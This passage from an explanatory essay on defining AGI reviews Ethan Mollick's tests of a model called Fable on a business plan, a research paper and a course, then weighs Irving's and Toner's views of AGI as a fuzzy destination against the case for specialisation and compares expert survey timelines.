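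One of the difficult assignments Mollick gave Fable was to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need only 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his business students had produced the plan. But he stopped the experiment before Fable could try to run the company, so he didn't learn whether it could meet even a modest version of Huang's test from March.

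Mollick also asked Fable for an original research paper. The paper found that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about as much when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model added a new analysis in response to each criticism and never cut anything. The model also didn't register its plans publicly before starting, although he had asked it to, and no human had fully checked the results.

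When Mollick asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless. The model fixed such problems within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out. This matters under his definition because an expert who needs someone else to spot the faults isn't working as well as most experts do.

Mollick's verdict is easier to assess than Huang's because Mollick says what he tested and what went wrong. But he chose the assignments and judged most of the results himself, and a few trials can't show what a system can do on "most" tasks. A system that matches experts on exactly half of all tasks would still match them on at least four out of five randomly chosen tasks about 19% of the time. A firmer answer would require many more tasks, and judges who didn't know which work came from a machine.

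### One vague destination or several

Some people think this disagreement is to be expected. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area as seen from Los Angeles. A driver leaving Los Angeles doesn't need to know exactly where the Bay Area begins, because every town in it lies in much the same direction. Whether a particular town counts matters only when the driver gets close to the edge. On this view, the term "AGI" was a good guide while AI was further away, and people argue about it now because AI has reached the edge of what the term covers.

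Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" that looks like one thing from a distance but is many related points up close. She thinks the term was more useful in the past. People announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others say it is a decade or more away. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect that we will know AGI when we see it.

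The opposing view is that AGI was never a single destination. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue that AGI is a flawed concept even in its most coherent form and that AI should specialise. To adapt Irving's comparison, it is as if several people in Los Angeles had agreed to drive to "the city" when one meant San Francisco, another Las Vegas and another Phoenix. They would have needed different roads from the start, and their routes would not converge as they neared their destinations.

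Both views predict growing disagreement, so its growth doesn't help us choose between them. But if Irving is right, the arguments should die down once AI is well past the edge, just as nobody in the middle of San Francisco wonders whether they have reached the Bay Area. A pollster could check this by putting the same definition to researchers every year. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed. If that share rose to nearly everyone within a few years, it would favour Irving. The other view would be favoured if the share stuck at around half while machines took over one occupation after another.

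The two views also lead to different predictions about research. If there is one destination, work that brings AI closer to one definition should usually bring it closer to the others. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, which supports Irving's view. But both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, and skill at mathematics hasn't given robots the dexterity of an eight-year-old. The early work on chess also counts against Irving's view, because the researchers were confident they were heading in the right direction, but their work led only to better chess programs.

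The clearest evidence would be the time between AI meeting the first definition of AGI and meeting the last. AI had met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition by 2023, 68 years after the Dartmouth proposal. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. If AI meets that definition last, and on that date, the gap will be 19 years, which is short compared with the 68 years before it. But the same survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2098. If that date marks the last definition, the gap will be 75 years, longer than the time AI took to meet the first, and Irving's driver will have been wrong to think of the range of definitions as an edge.
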